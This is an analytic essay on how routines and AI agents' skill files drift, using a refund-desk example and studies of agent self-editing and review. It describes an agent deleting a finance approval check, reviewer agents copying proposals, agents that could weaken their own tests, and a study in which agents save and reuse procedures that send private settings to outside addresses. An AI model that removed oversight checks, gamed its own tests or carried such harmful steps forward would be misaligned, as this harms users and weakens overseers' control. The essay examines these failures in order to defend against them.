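The card game leaves out conflict, a large part of organizational life, because its players share one reward. In a firm, a way of working usually suits some people better than others. Nelson and Winter therefore describe a routine as a truce. People could argue about who decides and who bears the burden every time the matter came up, but they usually settle into an arrangement that each side can tolerate and keep working without open conflict. The terms are often unwritten, and trying to spell them out might restart the argument. People also become wary of changing the routine, even where an outsider sees an obvious improvement, because the other side may see the change as an attempt to gain an advantage.

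Zbaracki and Bergen (2010), in *When Truces Collapse*, studied such a truce at a manufacturing company where marketing and sales were both involved in adjusting prices. While the adjustments were small, each group did its part and their differences stayed hidden. When the company took on a major price change, the truce broke down and the two groups came into open conflict. This close study of one company over time shows that a routine can run smoothly for years despite an unresolved disagreement. An observer who saw only the small adjustments might not have guessed that the two groups disagreed.

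Suppose the kitchenware shop also sells to restaurants. Any restaurant refund above $500 needs approval from both sales and finance, who look at the same form. Over the past year, finance has approved all 140 requests that reached it, on average two days after sales did. The agent that maintains the skill file notices this and removes the finance approval from its next draft. It predicts, probably correctly, that restaurants will get their money two days sooner.

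The rule dates from a dispute before the shop had any agents. Sales staff, who earn commission on orders, had been promising restaurants generous refunds to keep them buying, while finance had to answer for the losses. Finance wanted to take over refund decisions, but sales refused to let accountants decide how to treat its customers. They agreed to require two signatures, and since then sales staff have not submitted requests they expect finance to turn down. Because the log doesn't include requests that nobody made, the approval rate would be perfect whether the check was useless or worked extremely well.

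Once the second signature is gone, sales staff can go back to promising refunds. Finance will notice the cost within a quarter or so, and could respond by paying approved refunds more slowly, demanding a monthly cap, or asking to see the small refunds too. Delays elsewhere may then cancel out the two days saved, and the change may cause some bad feeling. The agent would have had no warning of this. Liu observes that agents do not defend their status or form informal coalitions, so an agent reading the log has no stake in the settlement and no memory of the dispute behind it. This makes agents good at finding duplicated steps, but someone else has to know why the people involved put up with those steps.

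Sometimes the deletion would still be right. If the shop now subtracts refunds before it calculates commission, sales staff no longer gain from promising them, and the cause of the quarrel is gone. Nelson and Winter used truces to explain why routines persist, but that doesn't mean every truce should last. A truce can suit both departments and be bad for everyone else. Here the restaurants wait two extra days so that sales and finance can avoid an argument, and a manager might reasonably decide to have the argument.

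The shop could find out fairly easily by asking both departments what the second signature is for and then, if they agree, suspending it for two months. It should track the number and size of requests as well as the delay. If the number and size stay the same, the signature was probably unnecessary. If sales suddenly submits twice as many requests, the signature was probably limiting them, and the shop can restore it.

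### Habits that agents form without instructions

Groups of language models can develop shared habits on their own. Unlike a truce, this doesn't require parties with something to lose. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) showed this with groups of 24 to 200 agents playing a naming game. In each round, a program picks two agents at random and asks both to choose a name from the same list, for example a letter of the alphabet. Both gain points if their choices match. Otherwise, both lose points and are shown each other's choice. Each agent's memory covers only its own last few rounds. It isn't told that it belongs to a group or what the group as a whole is doing.

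At first the agents choose different names. An agent that has just scored with a name has a reason to use it again, and an agent that has just failed has seen another name that might work next time. If one name happens to become slightly more common, agents that use it match more often and earn more points, so it spreads further. The groups in the experiment ended up with a shared name, although nobody had told them which one to use or that they should all agree.

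Ashery and colleagues also tested agents individually, before they had any history of play. In some cases the agents showed no preference among the names when tested alone, yet groups of them settled on certain names more often than chance would explain. This bias came from the interaction, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed it. The researchers also added agents that stuck to a different name. Once there were enough of them, they could get the whole group to switch to that name, though the number needed depended heavily on the model.

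The agents in this artificial game earned points for matching, and few workplaces reward agreement so directly. Agents that pass work to each other do have a similar incentive, because their work is finished only when the next agent accepts it. They also need some memory of earlier cases, either their own or shared. Without it, they can still behave alike, but only because they share a model and a file.

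The refund desk's reason codes would be a likely place for such a habit. Suppose that one agent closes cases and another reads the codes to decide which carrier to bill. Some parcels arrive both late and broken, and the skill file has no rule for them. The first agent uses the damage code for these parcels and notes in the shared memory that cases marked "damaged on arrival" are accepted without questions, while those marked "late delivery" are often sent back with one. Other agents read the note and do the same. After a month, nearly all such parcels carry the damage code, and the shop's figures attribute these refunds to breakage alone, even though the parcels were also late.

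A reviewing agent might not flag the habit, particularly if it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews. Liu warns that several agents that share a model, a prompt and a source of evidence can look like independent judges while repeating each other's errors. A process like Anthropic's dreaming could then write the habit into the procedure.

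## How procedures change through copying and small edits

Once a revision writes a habit into the skill file, the next revision starts from the altered text. Many rounds of this can produce drift, which is gradual change in a procedure or routine through small steps that nobody planned as a whole. The refund desk might go from "send a photograph" to "send a photograph if possible", then to "describe the damage", and finally to paying without asking anything. Each step could have a good reason, even though nobody decided to stop asking for evidence.

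Planned redesign differs from drift because someone chooses a new way of working and changes the procedure to match. For example, the manager might drop the photograph rule because the carrier now photographs every parcel. A one-off error, such as an agent writing 13 days instead of 30, is also different from drift. A colleague can find it by comparing two versions, though it can start a drift if later revisions build on it. Drift can also improve a procedure, as when a file gradually comes to count the 30 days from delivery, which is closer to what the staff want.

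Human routines drift even without AI agents. *The (N)Ever-Changing World* used invoice-processing records to show that routines produced hundreds of different patterns of action, which changed significantly over five months with no apparent outside intervention. The changes did not seem to reflect learning or better performance.

People inside a process may not notice that it has changed. In *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs*, Pentland, Vaast and Ryan Wolf followed four dermatology clinics for two years using time-stamped logs from their medical records system. The logs showed sudden changes in all four clinics at once. Clinic staff were unaware of the changes, and IT staff ruled out system upgrades and data retrieval errors as causes. These logs reveal more about record-keeping than about treatment. Drift is also typically more gradual than the changes they showed, but that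 could easily make it harder for staff to notice.

### Practical drift and exact copies

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, used the term "practical drift" to help explain an accident in April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Over about three years, the units involved had gradually moved away from the written procedures in ways that suited their own daily work. For example, the helicopters used a different radio frequency from the fighters and sent an identification code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone. These habits had caused little trouble while the units rarely depended on one another. When the accident happened, they did depend on one another, and each unit assumed that the others still followed the original rules.

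One accident is not enough to establish how often this happens, but the same mechanism could easily apply to agents. Suppose the kitchenware shop opens a second desk for garden furniture and gives it a copy of the first desk's skill file. A separate maintaining agent revises each desk's file from that desk's log. After six months, the 30 days run from delivery in the kitchenware file but from dispatch in the garden file, because garden furniture arrives in several parcels. Both rules work until the shop lets either desk take any case during the Christmas rush. A customer who ordered a teapot and a bench then gets different answers depending on which desk opens the message.

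In *Replication as Strategy* (2001), a study of companies that grow by opening many similar outlets, Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski gave advice that would limit such changes. Because a company rarely knows exactly which details make an outlet succeed, they recommended copying a working example as exactly as possible, including details that seem pointless, and adapting the copy only once it performs as well as the original. If the new outlet is failing, its manager can then compare it with the original to look for the cause. Their argument draws mostly on chains, whose outlets face fairly similar conditions, so the advice would be weaker for a shop that starts selling in a country with different consumer law.

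Agents make one part of exact copying almost effortless, because a computer can duplicate a skill file without changing a character. But Winter and Szulanski's working example is a whole site, with its people, equipment and habits. The garden desk received the kitchenware desk's text but not Dana's knowledge of which carrier's depot breaks things. *Process Multiplicity and Process Dynamics* (Pentland, Mahringer and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a process is harder to copy the more ways it can unfold. This would make the refund desk harder to copy than its one-page document suggests.

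### Rules that bend, pile up or overwrite others

*SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of drift in agent-written files. In this system, a weaker model attempts a task using the current skill file. If it fails, a stronger model attempts the same task, and an editing agent compares the two attempts and drafts a change to the file. The weaker model then tries again with the changed file. The system keeps a change only if this attempt succeeds, so every change in the file has fixed at least one failure. It stops after three unsuccessful rounds.

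The files still drifted when the editing agent could not look up the history of earlier changes. Shi and colleagues found three patterns in the records, including one they call case-specific drift, in which a rule keeps moving toward the latest case. For example, an agent that answered questions about scanned documents had a rule for reporting numbers. An early edit made it keep units, as in "10 mg". A later edit made it drop units that the question already stated, such as kilograms or a percent sign, and another changed the rule again to deal with currency. Each edit made sense for the case behind it, but without the earlier cases to compare, the editing agent could not tell which part of the rule to leave alone.

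In skill-bloat drift, a file fills up with details that mattered only once. After practice on at most 80 spreadsheet tasks, one file grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words. Some rules described how to repair particular cells, such as P6:Q6, which would rarely help with another spreadsheet. When the editing agent could consult the history, it produced 6 rules and 522 words for the same kind of task. These rules covered general operations, such as looking up values and cleaning numbers.

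In destructive-update drift, an edit removes something useful. One rule in the spreadsheet file gave a method for calculating bonuses that rise with income, including how to read currency amounts and apply the limits of each income band. A later edit turned this rule into general advice to write working code instead of an outline. That advice fixed a failure, but the agent became worse at calculating bonuses.

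Shi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the patterns, so they do not show how common each pattern is. All three patterns could plausibly occur at the refund desk, where the agent might change the rule for late parcels after every unusual complaint, add a separate rule for a blue casserole dish with a loose lid, or replace the photograph rule with a general instruction to be helpful.

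Extra checks can build up in the same way as extra rules. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) started with workflows for simple customer-service tasks at an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, then had a model rewrite them repeatedly to handle complex tasks. The model kept adding validation steps, each reasonable by itself, until the workflow rejected valid but slightly unusual actions and ended some cases it could have rescued. The final workflows passed 41.8% of simple tasks on average. When instructed to preserve the original workflow's main goals and limits, the same model produced workflows that passed 52.8%, and performance on complex tasks was also better, at 33.4% rather than 23.9%.

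### How rules disappear

A file can also lose rules because it has a maximum size. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues gave agents a limited store of skills for solving mathematics problems. The agents worked on algebra, then geometry, then number theory, adding skills as they went. When the store was full, the system deleted the least-used skills. Agents stopped using geometry skills once they moved on to number theory, so the system deleted those skills.

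The researchers compared this with a version that merged related skills and protected those that had been useful before. The protected version scored higher in every subject, but only by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The largest gains were in number theory, the most recent subject, so the loss of older skills cannot fully explain the difference. The two models tested, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini, are also much less capable than current ones. The experiment clearly shows that deleting skills based on how often they are used removes older ones, but it gives only weak evidence that this does much harm.

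Yu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why some updates damage old abilities. Suppose the agent already performs as well as it can on its old tasks, and an update then moves it a small distance η in the direction g that most improves the new ones. The loss on the old tasks rises by approximately

(η²/2) gᵀHg,

where H measures how sensitive performance on the old tasks is to changes in each direction. Two updates of the same size can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether they touch something the old tasks rely on. The formula assumes smooth changes, which suits the numerical weights inside a model better than it suits sentences in a file. The same reasoning applies loosely to text, however. Replacing "delivery" with "purchase" in the refund rule changes one word and affects every late parcel, while a new greeting may change a whole paragraph without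 affecting any decision.

Some systems rewrite the entire file each time, so they can lose much of it in a single step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. An agent kept a file of lessons while working through AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. At step 60, the file contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the file in 122 tokens. Accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached without a file. The paper calls this context collapse. Its solution is to store lessons as separate items, let the model propose changes to individual items, and have ordinary software merge the changes into the file. This is close to Winter and Szulanski's advice, since everything outside the edit stays an exact copy.

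A collapse of this size is fairly easy to catch because a simple program can flag a file that loses 99% of its length. Slow losses are harder to see. Suppose a skill file has 40 rules and each full rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping each rule. About two in three rewrites would lose nothing (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67), so the process would look reliable to anyone who checked only a few. But after 50 rewrites, the expected number of surviving rules is 40 × 0.99^50, or about 24. An agent that rewrites the file every night would reach that point in under two months, while a person who revises it twice a year would take 25 years.

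The 0.99 is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that every rule is equally likely to be lost and that nobody restores a lost rule. Staff would probably notice within days if the 30-day limit disappeared from the file. Rules for rare cases are much more likely to disappear. Suppose that 30 of the 40 rules are used regularly and each have a 0.999 probability of surviving a rewrite, while the other 10 cover rare cases and each have a 0.963 probability. The average is still 0.99, but after 50 rewrites about 28 or 29 of the regularly used rules remain and only one or two of the rules for rare cases.

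An agent has an understandable reason to drop a rare rule, because recent sessions seldom show anyone using it. For example, the refund file might say that if a manufacturer has recalled a product as dangerous, the customer gets a refund whatever the date and must not post the product back. If one request in 500 concerns a recall and the maintaining agent reads the latest 100 cases, there is an 82% chance (0.998^100) that none of them involves the rule, in which case it looks like clutter. Warp's instruction to redraft the whole file and delete guidance that no longer applies is a sensible response to bloat, but it would put such a rule at risk unless the agent can tell that a rule missing from recent cases may still be needed.

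### Small changes and sudden jumps

Drift may also speed up. Researchers who study drift often describe a process as a network in which each point is a step and each link shows which step can follow another. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Digitized Organizational Routines*, Peng Liu (2013) gives the example of a university department that identifies candidates for a teaching post, screens them and submits a list to the provost's office. The office approves the list 90% of the time, and interviews follow. The other 10% of the time, the department must identify more candidates.

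Pentland, Liu and colleagues (2021) discuss their 2020 simulation of such networks in *Can Small Variations Accumulate into Big Changes?* The simulation adds and removes links a few at a time. These changes make little difference for a while, but the network can gradually approach a state that physicists call self-organized criticality. The usual illustration is a pile of sand that builds up grain by grain until one more grain can set off an avalanche. Near this state, another small change to the process can cause a burst of complexity and a major change in its structure.

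Small changes can have such unequal effects partly because the effect of an edit depends on how many paths the process already has. Suppose a refund passes through ten stages, with one way to complete each. There is one path through the process, and an alternative at one stage adds a second. If each stage can be completed in two ways, there are 2^10, or 1,024, paths, and one more optional stage adds another 1,024. Either edit may take only one line in the file. This example leaves out the removal of links and does not reproduce the sudden change in the simulation.

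Real processes can have far more paths. In their paper on process multiplicity, Pentland and colleagues estimated from staff interviews that a patient's visit to one dermatology clinic could follow about 17 billion paths, although staff usually had only one to five typical choices at each step. Many of these paths differ only trivially, and most will never occur. The estimate also assumes that early steps do not limit what can happen much later. Even if the estimate is far too high, a reviewer could not check the effect of an edit by going through every path.

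The simulation predicts that sudden changes are likely with adaptive programming, in which the system adjusts what it does based on what has happened before. It predicts none with deterministic programming, in which the same situation always leads to the same next step. A refund form with fixed fields is close to the deterministic case, while a skill file that an agent revises every night from the desk's log is much closer to the adaptive one. This comparison is an inference, because the simulation was not about language models.

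Pentland, Liu and colleagues argue that large changes require both accumulation and forgetting. If a process kept every old path, small variations would accumulate without transforming it. When old paths also fade, something that was once possible can become impossible. At the refund desk, agents might stop offering to replace broken items because refunds are faster. If a later revision then deletes the replacement instructions, a customer who wants a new teapot can only get her money back.

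These results follow from the model's assumptions. All change comes from inside the process, which excludes new competitors, new laws and managers with plans of their own. The network shows the order of steps but not who has time to do them or which of them happen at once. The model therefore cannot show how often real firms approach a critical state, how many edits it would take to get there, or whether a burst of complexity would hurt a business. The paper presents its conclusions as propositions for other researchers to test in organizations, and a firm could begin by counting the paths in its own logs each month.

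### Keeping the reasons for each rule

If forgetting is part of the problem, software may help because it can keep much better records than people do. Anthropic's memory stores already keep earlier versions and an audit log. SKILL-KD also uses the history when editing. It records each change with a short reason and a link to the attempts that led to it. Before changing the file, the editing agent can look up related changes and read the original attempts. It then adds a rule, modifies or deletes an existing one, or leaves the file alone if the new case is too unusual. In the example about units, this let the agent recover the earlier cases and write two stable rules, one for units that the question already states and one for currency symbols.

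Shi and colleagues tested the value of this history by removing the editing agent's access to it. They kept a separate file for each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score with history | Score without history | Rules with history | Rules without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 79.2% | 79.2% | 15 | 17 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet work) | 24.3% | 14.6% | 6 | 50 |
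| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 89.3% | 87.4% | 9 | 9 |
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 54.8% | 27.4% | 4 | 5 |
| ALFWorld (tasks in a simulated home) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 4 | 4 |

The average score was 66.8% with the history and 58.7% without it. Nearly all of the difference came from spreadsheets and mathematics. The mathematics file had almost the same number of rules in both versions, so its length is unlikely to explain why the mathematics score halved without the history. The content of the rules probably mattered more. The files that the agent edited without the history still helped, since the same model averaged only 43.5% with no file.

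The test supports the reply, but it has limits. Each score comes from a single run, and the mathematics test has only 124 questions. The model that used the files had only about four billion parameters, and a stronger one might cope better with a poor file. The files also came from just 35 to 400 practice tasks per benchmark, far fewer than a busy desk would handle in several years.

A workplace would have other difficulties keeping such a history. The link from the recall rule to the case behind it works only while the shop keeps that case, and privacy rules may require the shop to delete customers' messages. Some reasons never enter the log, such as the quarrel between sales and finance that led to the second signature. The shop could partly solve this by asking staff to explain in one sentence every rule that has no case attached, and by marking rules for rare but serious cases so that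 an agent cannot delete them for lack of use. Approval tests could also include an old recall case, so that a procedure without the recall rule would fail.

### One model writing for many firms

An edit history protects a firm's own rules, but it doesn't keep different firms' rules from being similar. Selection, in Nelson and Winter's sense, needs firms that do things differently. If thousands of shops ask the same model to write their refund procedures, they may all start with much the same text and the same gaps. A fraudster who finds a way around one shop's procedure could then use it on many others.

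Experiments with other kinds of writing give some reason to expect AI-written procedures to resemble each other. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were more alike. Using a different company's model may not reduce the similarity much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Refund procedures should vary more than these metaphors did, because each procedure has to fit a business and its customers.

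Other evidence suggests that similar first drafts could turn into quite different routines. The dermatology clinics belonged to one medical center and used one records system, yet they differed substantially in the number of paths a visit could take. Pentland and colleagues link this to how each clinic organized and managed its work. The study of invoice processing found that more automation can sometimes increase variation. Agents that revise their files from local logs would also receive different corrections from different staff.

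Much of that variety depends on people who adapt a procedure to their own workplace. If agents running on the same model write the file, follow it and interpret the log, fewer local differences may develop. Nobody appears to have measured this by comparing the procedures that one model has written for different firms. A researcher could collect refund files from similar shops, some written by people and some by agents, apply each file to the same hundred old cases, and count how often the decisions differ. Repeating the comparison after a year of revisions would show whether local experience had made the files differ more.

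Some loss of variety may be worth accepting. A small shop with no written procedure could get a decent one in minutes, and its customers would probably be better off. The harm would come later and affect everyone, because when all the firms in an industry handle refunds the same way, they have fewer chances to discover that another way works better.

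## How changes are approved, and what approval misses

Nelson and Winter located selection mainly in the market, where firms with profitable routines grow. Edits to a skill file face an earlier selection, when the shop decides which ones to promote. The maintaining agent may draft thirty edits in a month, but the desk's agents follow only those that are approved. Edits that do well on what the approval step measures will accumulate in the file, while qualities it doesn't measure are left to chance. If the shop promotes edits that shorten the time to close a case, it will get a faster procedure, but some of the speed may come from dropping a question that needed to be asked. Human authors face the same pressure, but an agent produces far more drafts to select from.

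### Four ways to approve an edit

Suppose the agent proposes to stop asking for a photograph when a claim is late. The shop could check this edit in four ways, which companies often combine.

An automatic test could replay several hundred old cases overnight, at little cost, and compare the results with staff's decisions. But the customers in those cases wrote when the shop still asked for photographs, so the test has no data on people who would falsely report a crack once the shop stopped asking.

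A second agent could read the edit and the reasons for it. It might catch a line that overrides the recall rule, which a replay would miss if none of the old cases involved a recall. But it can check the edit only against the files and logs it receives, and if it runs on the same model as the drafting agent, it may misread the log in the same way.

Dana could sign off on the edit herself, and she would remember the carrier's depot and know that she had made an exception, not a new rule. But she is short of time. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a team that can draft four tasks a day, review five and integrate nine. The slowest step limits output, so doubling the drafting speed raises output only from four to five. Raising review capacity to eight as well brings output to eight. Once agents speed up drafting, managers therefore have a reason to speed up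 review too, and the easiest way is to spend less time on each edit.

Finally, the shop could try the edit on half of its late claims. Only a trial shows how customers and staff respond to the new rule, but it can take a long time. If 3% of all cases lead to a complaint and an edit would reduce this to 2%, the shop needs about 3,000 cases under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of approving an edit that does nothing. At 100 cases a day, the trial would take two months. An agent that proposes an edit every night would propose sixty more in that time.

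### How many approved edits do nothing

Suppose agents propose 100 edits, of which 10 help and 90 are useless. The approval test has 80% power, meaning it promotes 80% of the edits that help. Its false-positive rate is 5%, so it also promotes 5% of the useless ones. On average, it promotes 8 helpful edits and 4.5 useless ones, so 36% of the promoted edits are useless. A manager who knows only that the test promotes 5% of useless edits might expect that share to be much lower.

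If p is the proportion of proposals that help, the useless share of promoted edits is

0.05(1 − p) / [0.05(1 − p) + 0.8p].

In this formula, the share does not depend on the number of proposals. If agents propose five times as many edits of the same quality, the share stays at 36%, but five times as many useless edits enter the file. The share rises when quality falls, which is likely if drafting takes almost no effort and the agents have already made the obvious improvements.

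| Edits proposed | Edits that help | Helpful edits promoted | Useless edits promoted | Useless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 500 | 50 | 40 | 22.5 | 36% |
| 500 | 20 | 16 | 24 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |

If fewer than about 6 in 100 proposed edits help, most of the edits that are promoted do nothing. These rates are only illustrative, and a firm would have to estimate its own.

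The shop might reasonably accept the third row of the table, since it gets 16 good edits instead of 8. That would make sense for the wording of a greeting, where a useless edit does little damage. But useless edits make the file longer, and agents miss more instructions in long files. Some edits that the calculation counts as useless would also do harm. An edit that makes the measured result worse will usually fail the test, but one that harms something else can pass as easily as a harmless edit. It may pass more easily if the harm itself improves the score, as when an agent closes cases faster by asking fewer questions.

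Allowing resubmission makes useless edits more likely to be approved. If an agent can rework a useless edit and submit it up to five times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the edit will pass about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5). Later attempts may be even more likely to pass if the agent can see which test cases it failed, because it can write rules for those particular cases.

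One remedy is to test every successful edit again on fresh cases. In the first example, 6.4 of the 8 good edits and about 0.2 of the 4.5 useless ones would pass both tests, which reduces the useless share to about 3%. The shop has to retest only a dozen or so edits, but it loses one or two good ones. The cases must be new because an edit that passed by luck on the first set would probably pass on that set again.

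### What agreement between reviewers is worth

A shop might add reviewers to catch more bad edits. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes and whether they say what they think. Wang studied both conditions in a simulation of tasks that have one right and one wrong answer. One agent proposes an answer and three others review it. Each agent is right 90% of the time on its own. On one task in ten, the simulation gives all four agents the same outcome, right or wrong. In some versions, a reviewer that sees the proposal may copy it instead of giving its own judgment.

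Without copying, the three reviewers unanimously approve 10.1% of wrong proposals. Nearly all of this comes from the shared outcomes, since three independent reviewers would all make the same mistake only once in a thousand tasks. When each reviewer has an 80% chance of copying, the unanimous approval rate for wrong proposals rises to 59.6%. The majority decision is then wrong on 9.64% of tasks, compared with 3.52% without copying. One agent working alone would be wrong on 10%, so the three reviewers barely reduce errors. Yet all four agents agree on 91.2% of tasks, up from 69.1% without copying, so a manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would think review had improved.

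In blind review, reviewers commit to an answer before they see anyone else's, so they cannot copy, and the error rate stays at 3.52%. Blind review does not prevent errors that agents share because of a common model or common training.

The public record may not show whether a team's agents share errors or its reviewers copy proposers. Wang demonstrates this with two versions of a team that has one proposer and one reviewer. In the first, the two agents share an outcome on 80% of tasks and the reviewer never copies. In the second, their errors are independent but the reviewer copies 80% of the time. In both versions, the agents are both right on 88.2% of tasks, both wrong on 8.2%, and disagree on 3.6%, so even an auditor who knew every correct answer could not tell from the votes which version produced them. Blind review would reduce the tasks on which both agents are wrong from 8.2% to 1%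 if the cause is copying, but would have no effect if the cause is shared error. A team could therefore find out which problem it has by making a random selection of its reviews blind.

Copying also weakens the common arrangement in which a person looks at a case only when the agents disagree, because the person never sees cases where a reviewer privately disagreed but copied the proposal. Still, a person should not necessarily overrule the agents when they all agree. In Wang's example with heavy copying, the agents are wrong in about 6.5% of those cases, so a person who is wrong 20% of the time would make the results worse.

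People who are less accurate than agents can still be useful if they make different mistakes. Wang searched for the most accurate arrangement of proposers and reviewers within a fixed budget, assuming that people were wrong twice as often as agents and cost four times as much. Reviewers copied half the time unless the review was blind. When the agents' errors were independent, the best choice was an agent proposer with six blind agent reviewers. When the agents always shared their errors, the best choice was a human proposer, one blind agent reviewer, and a second person to settle disagreements.

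These results follow from the numbers Wang chose, and Wang describes the study as exploratory. It doesn't show how often real agents copy each other. Wang also assumes that a reviewer learns nothing from another's opinion, although a colleague who points out the recall rule gives useful information. The shop can keep that benefit by letting reviewers talk after they record their first verdicts. In Wang's simulation, when there was no copying to prevent, blind review reduced the net value per task only slightly, from 0.874 to 0.871.

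It is hard for reviewers to judge a procedure edit independently, because the draft already shows what its author thinks. At the refund desk, the reviewing agents could first read a sample of late claims and decide whether such claims need a photograph before opening the draft.

### A written record for each change

Wang also proposes that every change should come with what the paper calls a change contract. It records what the change is, the evidence for it, what to compare it with, what it will cost, how long to follow it up, and when to undo it. For the photograph rule, it might look like this:

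| Part of the contract | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and proposer | Photograph rule in the refund skill file, proposed by the maintaining agent |
| Version | Version 41 of the file |
| Change | Late claims no longer need a photograph |
| Evidence | 60 late claims that staff paid without a photograph, with links to each case |
| Comparator | Late claims handled under the old rule in the same weeks, judged by the share of refunds wrongly paid |
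| Cost | 20 hours of staff time to check a sample of claims |
| Follow-up | Two months |
| Rollback | Restore the rule if the number of late claims rises by more than a fifth |

The version number prevents an agent from applying an edit to a file that someone else has since changed. The comparator matters because refunds could rise in December for reasons unrelated to photographs. Anyone who reads the evidence entry can check whether the 60 cases support the new rule, and can ask Dana about her teapot if it is one of them.

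Wang separates permission to try a change from evidence that it works. Before a trial, the organization checks that the proposer has the right to make the change and that the evidence and resources are available. It then uses the trial's results to decide whether to keep the change. The organization also keeps a record of rejected proposals, which would help the shop notice that an agent had already submitted the same idea four times. But it needs to limit its use of old evidence, which delayed adaptation in another of Wang's simulations when conditions changed.

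The right to edit a procedure should also be separate from the right to edit its test. Otherwise, an agent whose edits kept failing could make the test easier. Wang built a program that checks some parts of a contract. In one example, it lets a release owner change how work reaches reviewers but rejects the same person's change to the audit rule.

Ordinary records leave out much of how a change was approved. Wang looked at three merged changes to Flask, a widely used open-source tool for building websites. The public records contained 42 automatic checks and eight reviews, but one of the changes had no reviews. The records did not show who had the authority to approve a change at the time, what each reviewer had read beforehand, or how much effort the review took. Three changes from one project are a tiny sample, but a firm that keeps its skill files in software with similar records could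 easily have the same gaps.

If every corrected typing error needed a contract with eight entries, staff would stop reading the contracts. An agent can fill one in within seconds, which saves work but also makes it easy to produce a plausible contract for a bad edit. The comparator and rollback entries are the hardest to fake because other people can check them against later results.

### When a useful file contains a harmful step

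Many systems save a procedure because it completed a task, but completing a harmful task does not make a procedure safe. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings file to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. The agent saves it. Much later, when someone asks for the standard setup on a new copy of the project, the agent follows the saved procedure and sends out that person's private settings, although the request contained nothing harmful.

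To find out how often this happens, Mao and colleagues wrote 525 tasks in 25 series of 21. Each series alternated three malicious tasks with three related innocent ones until there were nine of each, then ended with three more innocent tasks in a new session. The agent's system updated its skill library after every group of three. The researchers erased everything except the library between tasks, so any later change in behavior had to come from the saved files.

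The tests covered four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and six methods of writing skills. One method works only with the agent Hermes, so there were 21 combinations. All 21 saved unsafe procedures, 19 loaded them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. During the learning tasks, 15 of the 21 also completed more of the harmless work than the same agent did without saved skills. A firm that judged these systems by how much work they completed could therefore approve the unsafe procedures along with the improvement.

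Human readers might not catch the problem either. A language model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and the average was 3.9 out of 5 for two of the methods on the agent OpenClaw. Further experience with innocent tasks did not reliably remove the steps. When the researchers mixed malicious and innocent tasks within the same update, later harm stayed about the same, because the unsafe step remained in the file while the useful parts improved.

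The study's findings apply less directly to ordinary workplaces because the unsafe behavior came from malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced those tasks with innocent ones, the average rate of later harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The experiment shows that a harmful procedure can persist after the request that led to it is gone, but not that agents often invent such procedures by themselves. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, far more than most offices would see. However, in two combinations that the researchers tested further, three malicious tasks were enough to raise later harm from 16.0% to 35.3%. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so other models might behave differently.

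At the refund desk, a fraudster could ask the agent to send a refund to a new bank card, saying the old one had expired. If the request succeeds, the agent might save "offer to use another card" as a helpful step. Later agents would offer this to honest customers too, and a thief who had broken into a customer's account could accept the offer.

SafeEvolve, the remedy Mao and colleagues propose, checks files both when an agent writes them and when another agent uses them. When an agent writes a file, one model looks for unsafe passages, and a second may delete or narrow them but may not add text. The repaired file replaces the draft only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. If the repair fails, the original enters the library with a record of the concern. For reuse, the system ranks files by usefulness and risk. When a task ends in harm, the system counts this against every file the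 agent loaded, and retires a file after enough such evidence.

The researchers compared SafeEvolve with other protections for two skill-writing methods on OpenClaw. SafeEvolve-UP is a variant that also replays harmless tasks before it accepts a repair. SecureClaw is an existing security tool that applies fixed rules. The "usefulness checks" row shows a version that uses the same controls as SafeEvolve but checks only whether a file helps with the work.

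| Protection | Later tasks that loaded an unsafe file | Later tasks with harm | Later tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| Usefulness checks only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced later harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but agents also completed fewer of the innocent tasks, because some repairs removed steps those tasks needed. The variant avoided most of that loss. Each figure comes from 150 tasks, so 4.0% and 5.3% differ by only two tasks, which is too few to tell which of the safest options is best. SecureClaw did about as well on harm while letting agents finish more work. SafeEvolve's advantage is clearer in the first column, since it kept most unsafe files from being loaded. That would matter if a file caused no harm in the test but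 could do so later.

Checks at reuse matter because a check at the time of writing cannot cover every later task. When Mao and colleagues turned off the rule that retires harmful files, the share of tasks that loaded an unsafe file doubled to 17.3%. The rule also works only when the harm is visible, and an agent at the refund desk might not learn for weeks that it had paid a thief.

### Rules from chemical plants and medical devices

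Two other fields already have official rules for approving changes that could hurt people. The texts show what regulators ask for, but not how well firms comply or how much harm the rules prevent.

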